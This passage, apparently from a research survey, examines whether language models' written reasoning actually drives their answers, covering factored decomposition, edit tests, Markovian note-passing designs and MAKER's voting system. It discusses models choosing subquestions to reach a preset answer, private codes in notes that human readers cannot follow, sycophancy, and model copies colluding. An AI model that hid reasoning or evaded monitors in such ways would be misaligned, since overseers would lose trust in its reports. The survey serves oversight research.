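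Some of those cases may be harmless. In one, the question was how to describe a shoe changing form at a certain heat. According to the altered subanswer, this was not the shoe's melting range. A later subanswer listed the melting range as a possibility again, and the model chose it in the last call. A reader could see this correction in the text. The published figures do not show how many errors the model corrected in its text and how many it ignored.

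A less obvious bypass is for the decomposing call to settle on an answer before it writes anything, then choose subquestions that lead there. If the user suggests that Paramore came before The Shins, a model biased toward agreeing might write subquestions about when Paramore's members first played together and when The Shins released their first album. Both answers could be true, and each call could answer in isolation, yet the comparison would be unfair. The subanswers would not reveal why the model chose those questions.

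Nothing forces the model to split the question. In one of the worked examples, the question is whether Michael Jackson was born in the United States, and the only subquestion is that same question. This is sensible for such a simple question and follows the instruction not to split more than necessary. But if the model did the same with a hard question, it would get its answer from one call, and the written record would contain an answer without any steps.

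These two calls probably also caused the 9.2 points that factored decomposition still lost to wrong suggestions, because a suggestion could reach the answering calls only if a subquestion repeated it. The paper does not report a test that removes the suggestion from the last call alone, which would show how much of the effect came through the choice of subquestions.

Sensitivity to errors is also not evidence that people can read the reasoning correctly. If the wording of a subanswer carried a hidden signal, replacing the subanswer would remove that signal and change the final answer, just as it would if the model relied on the plain meaning.

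Radhakrishnan and colleagues rejected one of their own results that seemed to favour factored decomposition. They asked a model questions about philosophy, politics and language research in prompts where the user first described their own views. A model that ignored those views would disagree with them about half the time. The model disagreed in 14.7% of cases with factored decomposition and in 4.7% with ordinary reasoning. But it openly wrote that it was trying to match the user's views, so the written reasoning was not hiding their influence. Factored decomposition probably did better because its subquestions left out who the user was, so the isolated calls lacked that information. The difference is therefore not evidence about faithfulness.

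### Editing a checklist to see whether the verdict follows

The last call has to turn a written intermediate result into an answer with the original question still in its input. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, March 2026) tested this step more precisely than inserting errors can. It used tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate result into the answer, so every edit to that result has one correct consequence.

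In one task, the model works through a short computer program without executing it and writes down the value of each variable. The program might add 1 to its input and then double the result. With an input of 3, the model writes that the intermediate value is 4 and answers 8. The researchers then change the 4 to a 7 and ask for the final answer again. A model that relies on its written steps should answer 14, while a model that recalculates from the program will answer 8.

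The other tasks were grading chemistry answers with a rubric, checking claims with a list of yes-or-no questions, and checking statements about a table by writing a database-style query. The researchers counted how often a model's answer matched its own intermediate result, and then how often it matched both before and after an edit. The table shows averages over twelve open models.

| Intermediate result | Matched before the edit | Matched before and after |
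|---|---|---|
| Chemistry rubric | 63% | 46% |
| Fact-checking list | 70% | 46% |
| Query about a table | 29% | 22% |
| Record of a program's steps | 46% | 23% |

The models came from the Qwen 3, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 families and had between 1.7 billion and 235 billion parameters. The researchers turned off the Qwen models' reasoning mode, so these results do not cover models that write long reasoning before they answer. Every model worked in a single context, without separate calls.

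On three of the tasks, the share fell by about 18 to 24 percentage points. The smaller fall for table queries is less reassuring than it looks, because the models already seldom gave the answer their own query implied.

Larger models did not always follow the text more closely. The largest Qwen model's answer matched its own record of a program's steps 74% of the time before the edit, but matched both before and after the edit only 16% of the time. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 60% and 43%. Somov and colleagues suggest that the stronger Qwen models could work out the result directly from the program and so had little need for the written steps. In chemistry grading, the model needs the rubric to find the grade, which is the number of items marked true, and the largest models lost only 6 to 13 percentage points.

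The models also tended to follow edits that introduced an error more readily than edits that corrected one. This matters for anyone hoping to oversee a model by correcting its intermediate results. For example, if a teacher corrects a wrongly marked rubric item, the grade may not change.

Stronger instructions to treat the intermediate result as the ultimate truth, even against common sense, helped little. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of answers that matched the intermediate result both before and after it was edited rose from 52% to 63% in chemistry but fell from 31% to 21% in fact-checking. In factored decomposition, telling the model in the last call to defer to the subanswers may be just as unreliable.

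Training the same model to prefer answers that follow the edited text raised the chemistry figure to 73%. In fact-checking, this training raised accuracy from 63% to 92% but did not make the model rely more on its checklist. The share of answers that followed the edits barely changed, from 31% to 29%.

Giving the last step to an ordinary program worked best. The model passed its checklist, query or record to a small tool that applied the fixed rule. Among the eight models tested this way, the gap mostly fell below three points. Part of the original gap may have come from mistakes models made while trying to follow the rule, and the tool prevents those too. In the task that used a record of a program's steps, Somov and colleagues think the tool stopped the stronger models from skipping the text and computing the answer themselves.

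A designer could apply the same idea to the question about The Shins by having a program compare the two years, so that the subanswers determine the answer. But most questions have no such rule for combining subanswers. The tool also does not control how the model fills in the checklist, so a model that has already judged a claim false can mark the items to match.

### Newer models and the price of hiding the question

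A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that repeated these faithfulness tests with separate calls on a current reasoning model, though it may have missed one. So the evidence for the benefit that Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured is still limited to one old model and four sets of short questions.

Newer models still have the problems that factored decomposition was meant to reduce. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed single steps from ordinary written reasoning and found that this almost never changed the answers of the reasoning model Grok-4. The paper notes that removing a step might also leave the answer unchanged because the model had reached the same conclusion in several ways.

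In *Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025), misleading prompts still lowered the accuracy of the reasoning model QwQ-32B on science questions from 97.1% to 86.5%. The model answered in a single context, and its loss of 10.6 points is close to the 9.2 points that factored decomposition lost in 2023, though the questions and prompts differ. Better models may have less to gain from separate calls than the 2023 model did.

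The effect of a wrong suggestion also depends on its form. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave recent models wrong suggestions in three forms. Two of them lowered accuracy by 11% and 7% in relative terms. The third, a wrong justification that another model had produced, lowered it by 34%. In factored decomposition, the last call reads text that other calls have written, so it may accept a convincing mistake from one of them.

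Systems that split tasks often do not isolate the parts. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) gives each subtask the original question along with the results of earlier subtasks. This helps the model keep track of the problem, but at every step the model can still answer directly from the original question without relying on the earlier results.

More recently, *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much isolation reduces performance. It tested 21 open models, including several reasoning models, on 200 problems from each of two mathematics tests. The main design passes a problem through four calls. The first lists the quantities in the problem and what it asks for, the second writes the expressions to compute, and the last two work out and state the answer. In the strict version, every call after the first sees only what the previous call wrote. The only difference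 in the other version is that every call also sees the original problem.

The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, for the model with the largest loss and for the three newest models in the study.

| Model | One ordinary call | Four calls that also see the problem | Four calls that see only the previous text |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12B | 79.5% | 55.5% | 15.0% |
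| gemma-4-12B | 86.5% | 82.0% | 45.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 81.5% | 78.0% | 55.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 71.0% | 65.5% | 55.5% |

These losses are far larger than the 4.2 points in the 2023 experiment, partly because mathematics problems contain details that every step may need. On a letter-manipulation task, the loss was smaller in all four comparisons that Bu and colleagues could make. The strict version also hides everything, including the results of earlier steps, except the previous message.

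The more important difference here is that the last call in factored decomposition sees the question and can make up for poor subanswers, whereas in the strict version, information about the problem reaches the answer only through the messages. The strict version therefore comes much closer to making the text causally necessary, although the first call could still solve the problem and pass on the result. Showing the problem to the later calls again typically recovered 63% of the accuracy the strict version had lost relative to a single call, but it also restored the direct route from problem to answer.

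Bu and colleagues recommend that a designer who can show the problem to only one later call choose the call after the message that lost information. For gemma-3-12B, in a design with one such message, this recovered 23.5 of the 25 points recovered by showing the problem to every call. But that call was the one that solved the problem, so a designer who wants the answer to depend on the written reasoning would be giving the full question to the call where a shortcut around that reasoning is most useful.

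Improving the messages avoids this conflict. Suppose a problem states that Anna has three more apples than Ben, who has five. If a call lists only the numbers and the question, it passes on "3", "5" and "How many apples does Anna have?", which doesn't show whether to add or multiply. Bu and colleagues instructed the listing call to keep every relationship between the quantities as well, while the later calls still received only the written message. In a three-call design, this cut the loss for gemma-3-12B from 36.5 points to 7.0, and it reduced the loss on MATH-500 for all nine models they tested.

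## Models trained to continue from a short written note

Bu and colleagues told the model what to write down for the next call, which reduced the drawbacks of hiding a problem. A designer can also train the model to write text that later steps can use. Two research groups did this in different ways. Both call their models Markovian, after the mathematical term for a process whose future depends only on its present state. In these models, the present state is a short piece of text.

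### Predicting the answer with the question removed

*Markovian Agents for Truthful Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) proposed a two-stage design. The model first reads a question and writes its reasoning, up to a fixed length. It then must predict the answer from that reasoning alone. Their later version, *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2026), describes the written reasoning as a bottleneck that all information must pass through from the question to the answer.

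Training rewards the model when its reasoning makes the right answer likely. With Q, R and A again standing for the question, the reasoning and the correct answer, the reward is

reward = ln P(A | R) − ln P₀(A | R₀)

P(A | R) is the probability that the model in training gives to the correct answer when it sees only R. R₀ is the reasoning that a frozen copy of the original model writes for the same question, and P₀ is the probability that the copy then gives to the correct answer. If the copy gives the correct answer a probability of 9% and the model in training gives it 90%, the reward is ln 10, or about 2.3.

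In one test question, the largest frog weighs 120 pounds, ten times as much as the smallest, and the task is to find the difference. If R leaves out the 120 pounds, the second stage does not have that number, so it is unlikely to predict the correct answer, 108, and the reward is low. For each question, training samples several pieces of reasoning and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. After training, the model wrote that the smallest frog weighs 120 / 10 = 12 pounds and that the difference is 120 − 12 = 108. The frozen copy set up the equation 10x = 120 and ran out of space before solving it.

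The same network handles both stages, so the reward changes it in two ways. The gradient, which gives the direction of each update, is the average of

reward × ∇ ln P(R | Q) + ∇ ln P(A | R)

The first term makes the network more likely to write useful notes, and the second simultaneously makes it better at predicting the answer from the notes it writes. A separate penalty, with a weight of 0.1, discourages text to which the frozen copy assigns low probability.

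This design makes the reasoning complete in Jia, Benton and Easley's sense. The question Q can affect the predicted answer A only through the reasoning R, so I(Q; A | R) is exactly zero.

The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. For the last column, Viteri and colleagues trained a second model in the same way but let it see the question when it predicted the answer.

| Questions | Before training | Trained, question hidden | Trained, question visible |
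|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| Simpler word problems (SVAMP) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| Sums of fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Average | 19.2% | 66.6% | 70.2% |

Hiding the question lowered scores by 3.6 points on average. The loss exceeded the margin of error only for school mathematics and knowledge questions. Bu and colleagues did no training and found losses of 15 to 65 points when they hid competition problems from later calls. The tasks and models differ, but the comparison suggests that training can remove much of the loss.

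The gains over the untrained model are less impressive than they look, because some of the improvement comes from learning to start on the problem sooner. The reasoning was limited to between 50 and 150 tokens, and the untrained model often used them up before making progress. When asked to add fifteen numbers, it recommended adding them in groups of two or three, without adding any of them. The training also failed in some cases. Qwen3 4B, a smaller model, rose from 13.0% to 71.6% on school mathematics but reached only 0.5% on the sums.

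### Does the answer depend on the steps?

Viteri and colleagues damaged the finished reasoning in five ways, such as deleting tokens or replacing characters, and at five levels of severity. On average, accuracy fell 8.9 points more for the model that could not see the question than for the model that could. The gap was 25.0 points on school science, 11.2 on the simpler word problems and about 5 on school mathematics and knowledge. Most of this gap follows from the design, since a model that still sees the question can use it to answer when its reasoning is damaged.

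On the sums, the gap was slightly reversed. Replacing 20% of the characters removed roughly half of the right answers from both models, and the researchers conclude that every digit in the chain matters. A simpler explanation is that the second stage ignored the steps and copied the final total. Most of the totals have three digits, and if each digit has an 80% chance of surviving, all three survive 0.8³ = 51% of the time, so copying could lose about as many answers. The test also doesn't show whether the model needed the steps to find the total, because the characters were replaced after it had finished writing.

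The researchers also gave the trained model's reasoning on school mathematics to three other models: Mistral 7B, Phi-3.5 Mini and the much older and smaller GPT-2. As the first model's training went on, its reasoning made the right answer more likely for these models too. GPT-2 could hardly decode a sophisticated code, so this is good evidence that the answer is in the text in ordinary language. It is weaker evidence about the steps, because a model can copy an answer stated at the end without following them. The reasoning about the frogs, for example, ends by giving the difference as 108 pounds.

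Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that although their design makes the text sufficient to produce the answer, the model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write a justification that happens to be correct. They think the length limit and the penalty make this unlikely, but they do not claim full faithfulness.

The original argument for the design relied on a stronger bottleneck. It assumed that the text the model has to predict is much longer than the reasoning, since otherwise the model could write the answer in its reasoning. The question sets do not meet this condition. For example, the sum of fifteen numbers below 100 is at most 1,485, which has only four digits, while the reasoning can run to 150 tokens.

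In a test on Wikipedia articles, the model reads 200 tokens of an article, writes a 50-token note, and then predicts the next 100 tokens from the note. Training raised the average log-probability of the continuation from −3.20 to −2.56. In one example, the passage explains apoptosis, a form of programmed cell death, and breaks off in the middle of a word: "Biochemical events lead to characteristic cell changes (morphology) an". The next characters are "d death". The untrained model commented on the passage's formal style, while the trained model wrote a shortened version that also ended in "an". A person summarising the passage would have dropped that fragment, but it helps to predict what comes next.

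### Cutting long reasoning into chunks

The second design comes from research on how much computing long reasoning requires. Current reasoning models may write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer, and producing each token requires looking up all the earlier ones. After L tokens, the model has made about L²/2 look-ups, so doubling the length of the reasoning quadruples this part of the work. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a model needs all of that earlier text, using a method called Delethink that deletes most of it at regular intervals.

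In the main experiment, one cut works like this:

1. The model reads the question and reasons as usual for up to about 8,000 tokens. If it finishes, there is no cut.
2. If it has not finished, the program stops it and keeps the last 4,000 tokens or so, called the carryover. It also keeps the first 100 tokens of the first chunk, which may contain a plan, and attaches them to the question.
3. The program removes everything else from the context and clears the network's stored internal results.
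4. The model reads the question and the carryover as a new prompt and writes up to 4,000 more tokens.

With four cuts, the model can write 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens without ever having more than about 8,000 tokens of reasoning in its context.

The third step matters if the reasoning is meant to pass through the text. Some models reduce computation with sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to a limited number of recent tokens. The internal results for those tokens were computed when older text was still in view, so they can contain information from it. Aghajohari and colleagues point out that Delethink keeps no such results after a cut, so information from a deleted passage can reach the next chunk only through the words in the carryover.

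The carryover is the unedited end of the previous chunk, not a summary, and it may begin in the middle of a calculation. The researchers did not instruct the model to prepare for the cut. They expected training, which rewards only correct final answers, to teach it to write down whatever it needs near the end of each chunk.

### Accuracy and computing cost

Aghajohari and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition-level mathematics problems, once with Delethink and once with ordinary reasoning of up to 24,000 tokens. The Delethink model did as well as or slightly better than the ordinary one on three mathematics competitions, graduate-level science questions and programming tasks. When the researchers let both models write more than in training, the ordinary one stopped improving at about 24,000 tokens, while the Delethink model continued to improve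 up to 128,000.

Models that had never been trained on chunked reasoning also performed well with it. The table compares their ordinary reasoning, up to 32,000 tokens, with Delethink. The chunked runs could be longer, which probably explains much of the improvement on AIME, a math competition for American high-school students.

| Model | AIME 2024, ordinary | AIME 2024, chunked | Science (GPQA-Diamond), ordinary | Science (GPQA-Diamond), chunked |
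|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 29.3% | 37.2% | 33.9% | 34.6% |
| R1-Distill 7B | 54.4% | 64.1% | 50.7% | 50.2% |
| R1-Distill 14B | 68.9% | 71.8% | 55.6% | 57.5% |

In a chunked run, the model looks back at no more than about 8,000 tokens of earlier reasoning for each new token, so reasoning of L tokens needs at most about 8,000 × L look-ups. For 96,000 tokens that is about 0.8 billion, compared with 4.6 billion for ordinary reasoning. Look-ups are only part of the computation, and the network has to process the carryover again after each cut, so Delethink needs slightly more computation than ordinary reasoning below about 30,000 tokens. At a million tokens it needs one-seventeenth as much. The researchers estimate that training a model to reason for 96,000 tokens on average would take 27 months on one H100, a high-end Nvidia processor, with ordinary reasoning and 7 months with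 Delethink.

Delethink also saves computing resources at shorter lengths, because long contexts take up memory. In the published version, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026) report that it generated text 40% faster and used 70% less memory with a limit of 24,000 tokens.

This work is useful to designers who want to restrict the text available to each call, although none of it aimed at faithfulness. It shows that a model can lose most of its earlier reasoning with little or no drop in accuracy on hard mathematics. With chunks of 8,000 tokens, the R1-Distill models did about as well with a carryover of 1,000 tokens as with 7,000.

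Qwen3-30B-A3B, a stronger model built for much longer contexts, needed chunks of 16,000 tokens to match its ordinary accuracy, and it benefited from a larger carryover. With chunks of 2,000 tokens, the R1-Distill models almost never finished, although training with chunks of that size helped somewhat. The crossword tests were meant to make the method fail, because the solver has to remember every word already entered. On 7 × 7 grids, Qwen3 did about as well with cuts as without them. On 14 × 14 grids, the share of correct words fell from about 24% to 20%.

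A typical carryover is still about ten textbook pages long, based on the researchers' estimate that 8,000 tokens fill about 20 pages. The results do not show that a model could work with a note of only one or two sentences, or with calls that each take a single step.

### Written summaries instead of raw text

Several groups have since replaced the raw carryover with a summary that the model writes. In *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the model decides when to stop and summarise, and in the next round it receives only the question and the latest summary. Its training examples had up to about 6,000 tokens of reasoning in a round and summaries of at most 1,000. Trained with rewards for correct answers, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 54.0% on four tests and took 100 seconds per question, compared with 47.3% and 149 seconds for the same model trained on ordinary reasoning.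 Cutting the reasoning at a fixed point instead of letting the model choose lowered accuracy by one to three points.

In *Reasoning Cache* (2026), Wu, Qu and colleagues use summaries of one or two paragraphs. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a budget of 16,000 tokens, then let it work through many more rounds. Its accuracy on the November 2025 problems of HMMT, a mathematics competition, rose from 40% at 16,000 tokens to nearly 70% at 512,000. *Test-time Recursive Thinking* (2026) compared a version of Markovian thinking that carries earlier answers forward with a method that keeps short notes on what had worked and what to avoid. The Markovian version levelled off at about 93% on AIME 2025, while the method with notes kept improving.

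Summaries make the system easier to oversee in one respect, because a person can read two paragraphs between rounds much faster than ten pages of unfinished calculation. But a summary leaves out most of the steps and may contain little more than a result. One problem in *Reasoning Cache* is to find a set of square numbers that together use each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once, with the smallest possible sum. According to the summary, the only valid set found after many trials was 1, 9, 25, 36 and 784. The summary does not list the trials, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the search missed a better set.

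### The question in every chunk

Delethink, InftyThink+ and *Reasoning Cache* all show the model the original question in every round. This keeps the details of the problem from being lost, but it also lets the model ignore the carryover and start again in any round. Wu and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the model can refine, extend or restart its earlier work in a later round. In the example with the square numbers, the model begins the next round by checking the proposed set against the problem.

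If the model starts over and solves the whole problem in one chunk of 4,000 tokens, people can still read its reasoning, provided that someone keeps a record of every chunk. The model didn't need the carryover, but it may still have needed the written reasoning as a whole. The bypass is more serious when the model goes directly from the question to the answer without relying on the written reasoning.

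Whether that route works depends on the difficulty of the task. The theorem in *Ceiling of a Task* holds even when the question stays visible, so on maximally serial tasks, seeing the question does not make up for the lost reasoning. But the theorem applies to a model that has to answer almost at once after the loss. A chunk has room for thousands of further tokens, so the theorem does not show that the carryover is necessary.

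Jia and Mu compare inserting an error into a model's reasoning to one agent reading another's work. If the question is easy and still in context, a model continuing from a flawed note may correct the note or ignore it, as their models often did with errors inserted on easy problems.

The evidence suggests that the models often did not need the carryover. When Aghajohari and colleagues trained a model to finish within 8,000 tokens, before the first cut would come, it scored only 5.5 points below the Delethink model. *Register Tokens for Bounded-State Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) later tested chunks that carry nothing forward, using models that fill in a stretch of text in several passes instead of writing it from left to right. On every mathematics test, an ordinarily trained model that started each chunk afresh beat the models trained to pass information between chunks.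 Differences in training may explain part of this, but those problems probably did not need the carried information.

Removing the question from later chunks would have a limited effect, because the model could copy the question into the 4,000-token carryover. Even the 100 tokens allowed for the frog problem were enough to repeat every fact in the question, so the second stage could have solved the problem from those facts without writing any steps. A reader would be able to see this from the facts in the note and the missing steps. A note too short to hold the problem would prevent this, but it might also be too short to hold the reasoning.

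### Why a useful note need not be readable

In both designs, training rewards text that helps the model reach the right answer, whether or not a person can understand that text. Suppose the model wrote "blue seven" for the frog problem and had learned to predict 108 after those words. P(A | R) and the reward would be as high as with the proper calculation. If the length limit were tight, the private code would have an advantage because it is shorter.

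A code hidden in the notes works only if the writer and reader agree on its meaning. Viteri and colleagues train both together, and the second term of the gradient adapts the reader to whatever the writer produces. Removing that term lowered average accuracy from 66.6% to 62.0%, although it raised accuracy on school mathematics from 57.1% to 62.2%. Updating only the writer would not prevent a code entirely, because the writer and reader share one network.

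Their 2024 paper defines a sender as truthful to a receiver if its messages help the receiver predict what it will observe. By that definition, a private code between two copies of a model counts as truthful. The published version uses "informative" instead, which fits better.

Text can also be readable for other reasons. The model starts out writing ordinary language, and short training may not move it far from there. The penalty in Viteri and colleagues' design keeps it closer to ordinary language, because the frozen copy assigns strange strings a low probability. GPT-2's success as a reader suggests that this was enough to keep the text readable in their experiments. But the penalty measures how unusual the text is, and ordinary text can still be misleading. The penalty may also do little against a message hidden in the choice between two natural phrasings.

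Delethink has no such protection. Aghajohari and colleagues switched the penalty off because recent practice had found that this improves performance. The reward is 1 for a correct answer within the budget and 0 otherwise. They speculate that a limited context may have the benefit of leading a model to "learn tokens that encapsulate broader ideas to save space", though they add that seeing this may take large-scale training. Someone reading the carryover would then find familiar words used with meanings that only the model uses. The researchers do not report testing whether people or other models can follow the carryover after training.

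Yan and colleagues come closest to such a test. They had a separate model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, write the summaries instead of the model doing the reasoning. Before the reasoning model was trained with rewards, the swap raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 29.5% to 32.4%. After the training, it lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 48.4%, with similar falls on two other tests. The researchers conclude that the model's summaries had become closely fitted to its own later reasoning. In a second experiment, the model from before this training continued from the trained model's summaries and did worse than the trained model.

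Neither result proves that the summaries had become harder to read. The trained model may have learned which facts are worth keeping, and the original model was weaker at mathematics. A clearer test would be to give the summaries to an equally strong model trained separately, or to ask people to predict the next round from them.

The first experiment also suggests that a designer who does not trust the model's own notes can have another model write them and lose one to three points of accuracy. Training had raised accuracy by 21.5 points, and about 19 of those remained when the separate model wrote the summaries. That model had no part in the training, so it could not have learned a private code there, though it might copy one without understanding it.

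Developers who care only about performance may not keep the notes in words. *Register Tokens for Bounded-State Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models* compares two ways of passing information from one chunk to the next: a short piece of text, and registers, which are lists of numbers that the network learns to write and read and that don't correspond to words. The registers scored 48.9 on one measure and 20.4 on another, while text scored 45.7 and 17.4. A developer who wanted readable notes would have given up about three points on each measure.

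## A million-step puzzle solved one step per call

Delethink carries up to about 4,000 tokens of text from one chunk to the next, enough for a copy of the question and a lot of unfinished work. MAKER, the system Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) describe in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, passes on only the positions of 20 disks and the last move. The researchers, most of whom work at the AI lab of the IT services company Cognizant, were aiming for reliability, but MAKER also comes closer than the earlier designs to sending everything that matters through the text.

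### One move per call

The task is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Earlier research found that leading models could write out the whole solution for five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

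In MAKER, each call makes one move. Every call gets the rules of the puzzle and the same strategy, which works for any even number of disks:

- If the last move did not move disk 1, the smallest, move disk 1 one peg clockwise (first to second, second to third, or third to first).
- If the last move did move disk 1, make the only legal move that leaves disk 1 where it is.

With two disks, for example, disk 1 goes to the second peg, disk 2 goes to the third, and then disk 1 goes on top of disk 2.

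The prompts differ from one call to the next only in the last move and the current contents of the pegs. The model reasons briefly, then writes its move and the new contents of the pegs. A program copies both into the next prompt and leaves out the reasoning. At step 950,202, the model used 256 tokens to write that disk 1 had to move next because disk 2 had just moved, find disk 1 on the first peg, move it to the second and list the new stacks.

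The program discards any reply that runs past 750 tokens or breaks the required format, for instance by leaving a disk out of the stacks, and asks again. It doesn't try to repair a malformed reply, because a model that gets the format wrong has often made an earlier mistake too. In one long reply, the model overlooked that disk 1 was on top of disk 2, so it counted three legal moves when, according to the instructions, there should have been only one. It then repeated the same arguments until it reached the length limit. About one in ten replies longer than 700 tokens was wrong, compared with roughly one in a thousand shorter ones.

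### Voting until one answer leads

If each step succeeds with probability p and errors are independent, s steps in a row succeed with probability p^s. At p = 0.99, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time, a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts, and a chain of a million steps would virtually never succeed.

MAKER therefore runs several calls for the same step and accepts an answer once it has k more votes than any other. Two replies count as the same answer only if their moves and stacks match exactly.

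The formula for this rule assumes the worst case, in which all wrong votes agree with each other. Suppose the right answer wins after w wrong votes and w + k right ones. Any particular sequence of such votes has probability p^(w+k) × (1−p)^w. Turning every right vote into a wrong one and the reverse gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability (1−p)^(w+k) × p^w. The first sequence is (p/(1−p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever w is. A right decision is therefore (p/(1−p))^k times as likely as a wrong one, which gives

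chance of a right decision = 1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)

Raising this to the power s gives the chance of completing the whole puzzle. The table shows the result for 1,048,575 steps.

| Lead required (k) | Puzzle solved if p = 0.99 | Puzzle solved if p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | practically never | practically never |
| 2 | practically never | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 99% | more than 99.99% |

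At p = 0.99, a lead of three gives about one wrong decision in 970,000, close to the number of steps in the puzzle. A lead of four gives about one in 96 million.

Longer tasks need only slightly more voting. At p = 0.99, raising the required lead k by one allows a task about 99 times as long with the same chance of success. So k grows with the logarithm of s, and the total cost grows in proportion to s × ln s. Calls for the same step can run in parallel, so running time grows only in proportion to s.

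Voting is much less effective when each call makes more moves. If a call made 1,000 moves at p = 0.99, only about one reply in 23,000 would be entirely correct, and the system would need a huge number of replies to find two that matched. Under the cost formula of Meyerson and colleagues, solving the puzzle this way would cost more than 10,000 times as much as using one move per call.

### Choosing a model and running the puzzle

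Before the full run, the researchers tested several models on random steps, which was easy because the strategy determines the right answer to each step. The error rate barely changed as they added disks. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, made the fewest errors, and gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token. But the cost of the whole task depends on both price and accuracy, and gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, was by far the cheapest proprietary model for the task. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have cost even less, but its hosting service was less dependable. Cognizant (2025) called it surprising that such small models gave the most reliability for the money.

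The researchers estimated that using gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models. A more expensive reasoning model would have cost more overall even if it had never made a mistake, because the puzzle required more than a million answers.

The researchers aimed for a 95% chance of success, which for gpt-4.1-mini required a lead of three votes at each step, or at least 3.1 million calls in total. The system made every move correctly. Few steps needed more than three votes, so the first three votes on each step accounted for nearly all of the cost.

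### Errors that the calls share

The formula assumes that each vote is an independent attempt. In a test on 10,000 steps, two runs of gpt-4.1-mini never made an error on the same step, which supports the assumption. The assumption held less well in the full run. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two steps at most, but the researchers counted many more when they accepted long replies and repaired malformed ones. Discarding those replies removed some of the shared errors, which Meyerson and colleagues consider more important than the small improvement in average accuracy.

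Step 10,241 took 18 votes. The third peg held eleven disks, from disk 14 at the bottom to disk 2 at the top. In several replies, the model read the list from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto it. The right answer eventually won, partly because the wrong replies gave two different versions of the resulting stack, which split their votes.

More voting makes a wrong answer more likely on a step that the model usually gets wrong, and one such step could ruin the whole run. If the model had a 40% chance of getting a step right on each vote, and the wrong votes all agreed, the right answer would win 23% of the time when a lead of three votes was required and less than 2% of the time when a lead of ten was required.

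This also limits the safety benefits that Meyerson and colleagues hope for. They argue that calls are easier to audit and contain when each sees only a small part of the task, and that running several independently makes it harder for them to collude. Seeing only a small part does limit what one call can do, but voting only removes behaviour that differs between calls, and copies of one model may all behave badly in the same way.

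### What passes from one call to the next

The stacks are causally necessary in MAKER because a call that did not receive them could not write out the new stacks for the next call. Every call also sees the rules and the goal, but these are the same at every step, so they give no information about where the disks are. In several earlier designs, giving later calls the original problem let them bypass the written reasoning, but it does not do so here.

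Anyone with the list of moves and stacks can also check each step against the rules, by hand or with a few lines of code. A call may still choose its move silently and then write an explanation that played no part in the choice, but that explanation does not go into the next prompt, and a reader can spot a wrong move without it. Calls also have little room to pass on other information, because each position has only one correct successor, and a call that altered the stacks to send a signal would be outvoted unless other calls altered them in the same way.

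These advantages depend on the puzzle. Its entire state fits into three short lists, and people had worked out in advance what information each call needs. A model checking whether a contract is fair, or looking for the cause of a software fault, has no such list of everything relevant from its earlier steps. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish finding a strategy (insight) from following it (execution), and they tested only execution. They also acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle.

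### Who decides how to split the task

In factored decomposition, the model had to split each question itself, and accuracy fell by 4.2 points. MAKER's designers split the puzzle themselves, so the two results are hard to compare, and MAKER's result is little evidence of how well a model can divide an unfamiliar problem.

Meyerson and colleagues took a first step in that direction with a system that multiplies large numbers. Some calls propose ways to break a problem into two simpler ones and a rule for combining the results, and others vote on the proposals. The system repeats this up to a fixed depth, then solves the smallest pieces, again by voting. With enough votes, it solved all the tested problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. The system had to find how to split each problem itself, although any model's training data will have included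 long multiplication many times.

An algorithm can also compute how to split a task. *An Approach for Systematic Decomposition of Complex LLM Tasks* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats a task as a set of variables with constraints between them. In its example, Alice has to meet Bob and Charlie separately. Bob is free only in the afternoon, so Alice has to see Charlie in the morning. The two meetings affect each other only through Alice's schedule, so a solver can treat them as two small problems whose solutions must agree on that schedule. The algorithm looks for a way to group the variables that makes the largest group as small as possible.

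On logic puzzles told as stories, the researchers compared showing the model all the conditions with showing it only those in the group it was working on. Showing only the group raised the share of puzzles solved from 49.3% to 58.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 21.5% to 36.5% for Llama 3 70B. The model still saw the whole story in every round, so it could still get the answer directly from the question instead of from the written reasoning. The method also needs a task that someone can write down completely as constraints, and Zhou and colleagues point out that a standard constraint solver could solve these puzzles without a language model.

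### Models that call themselves on parts of a text

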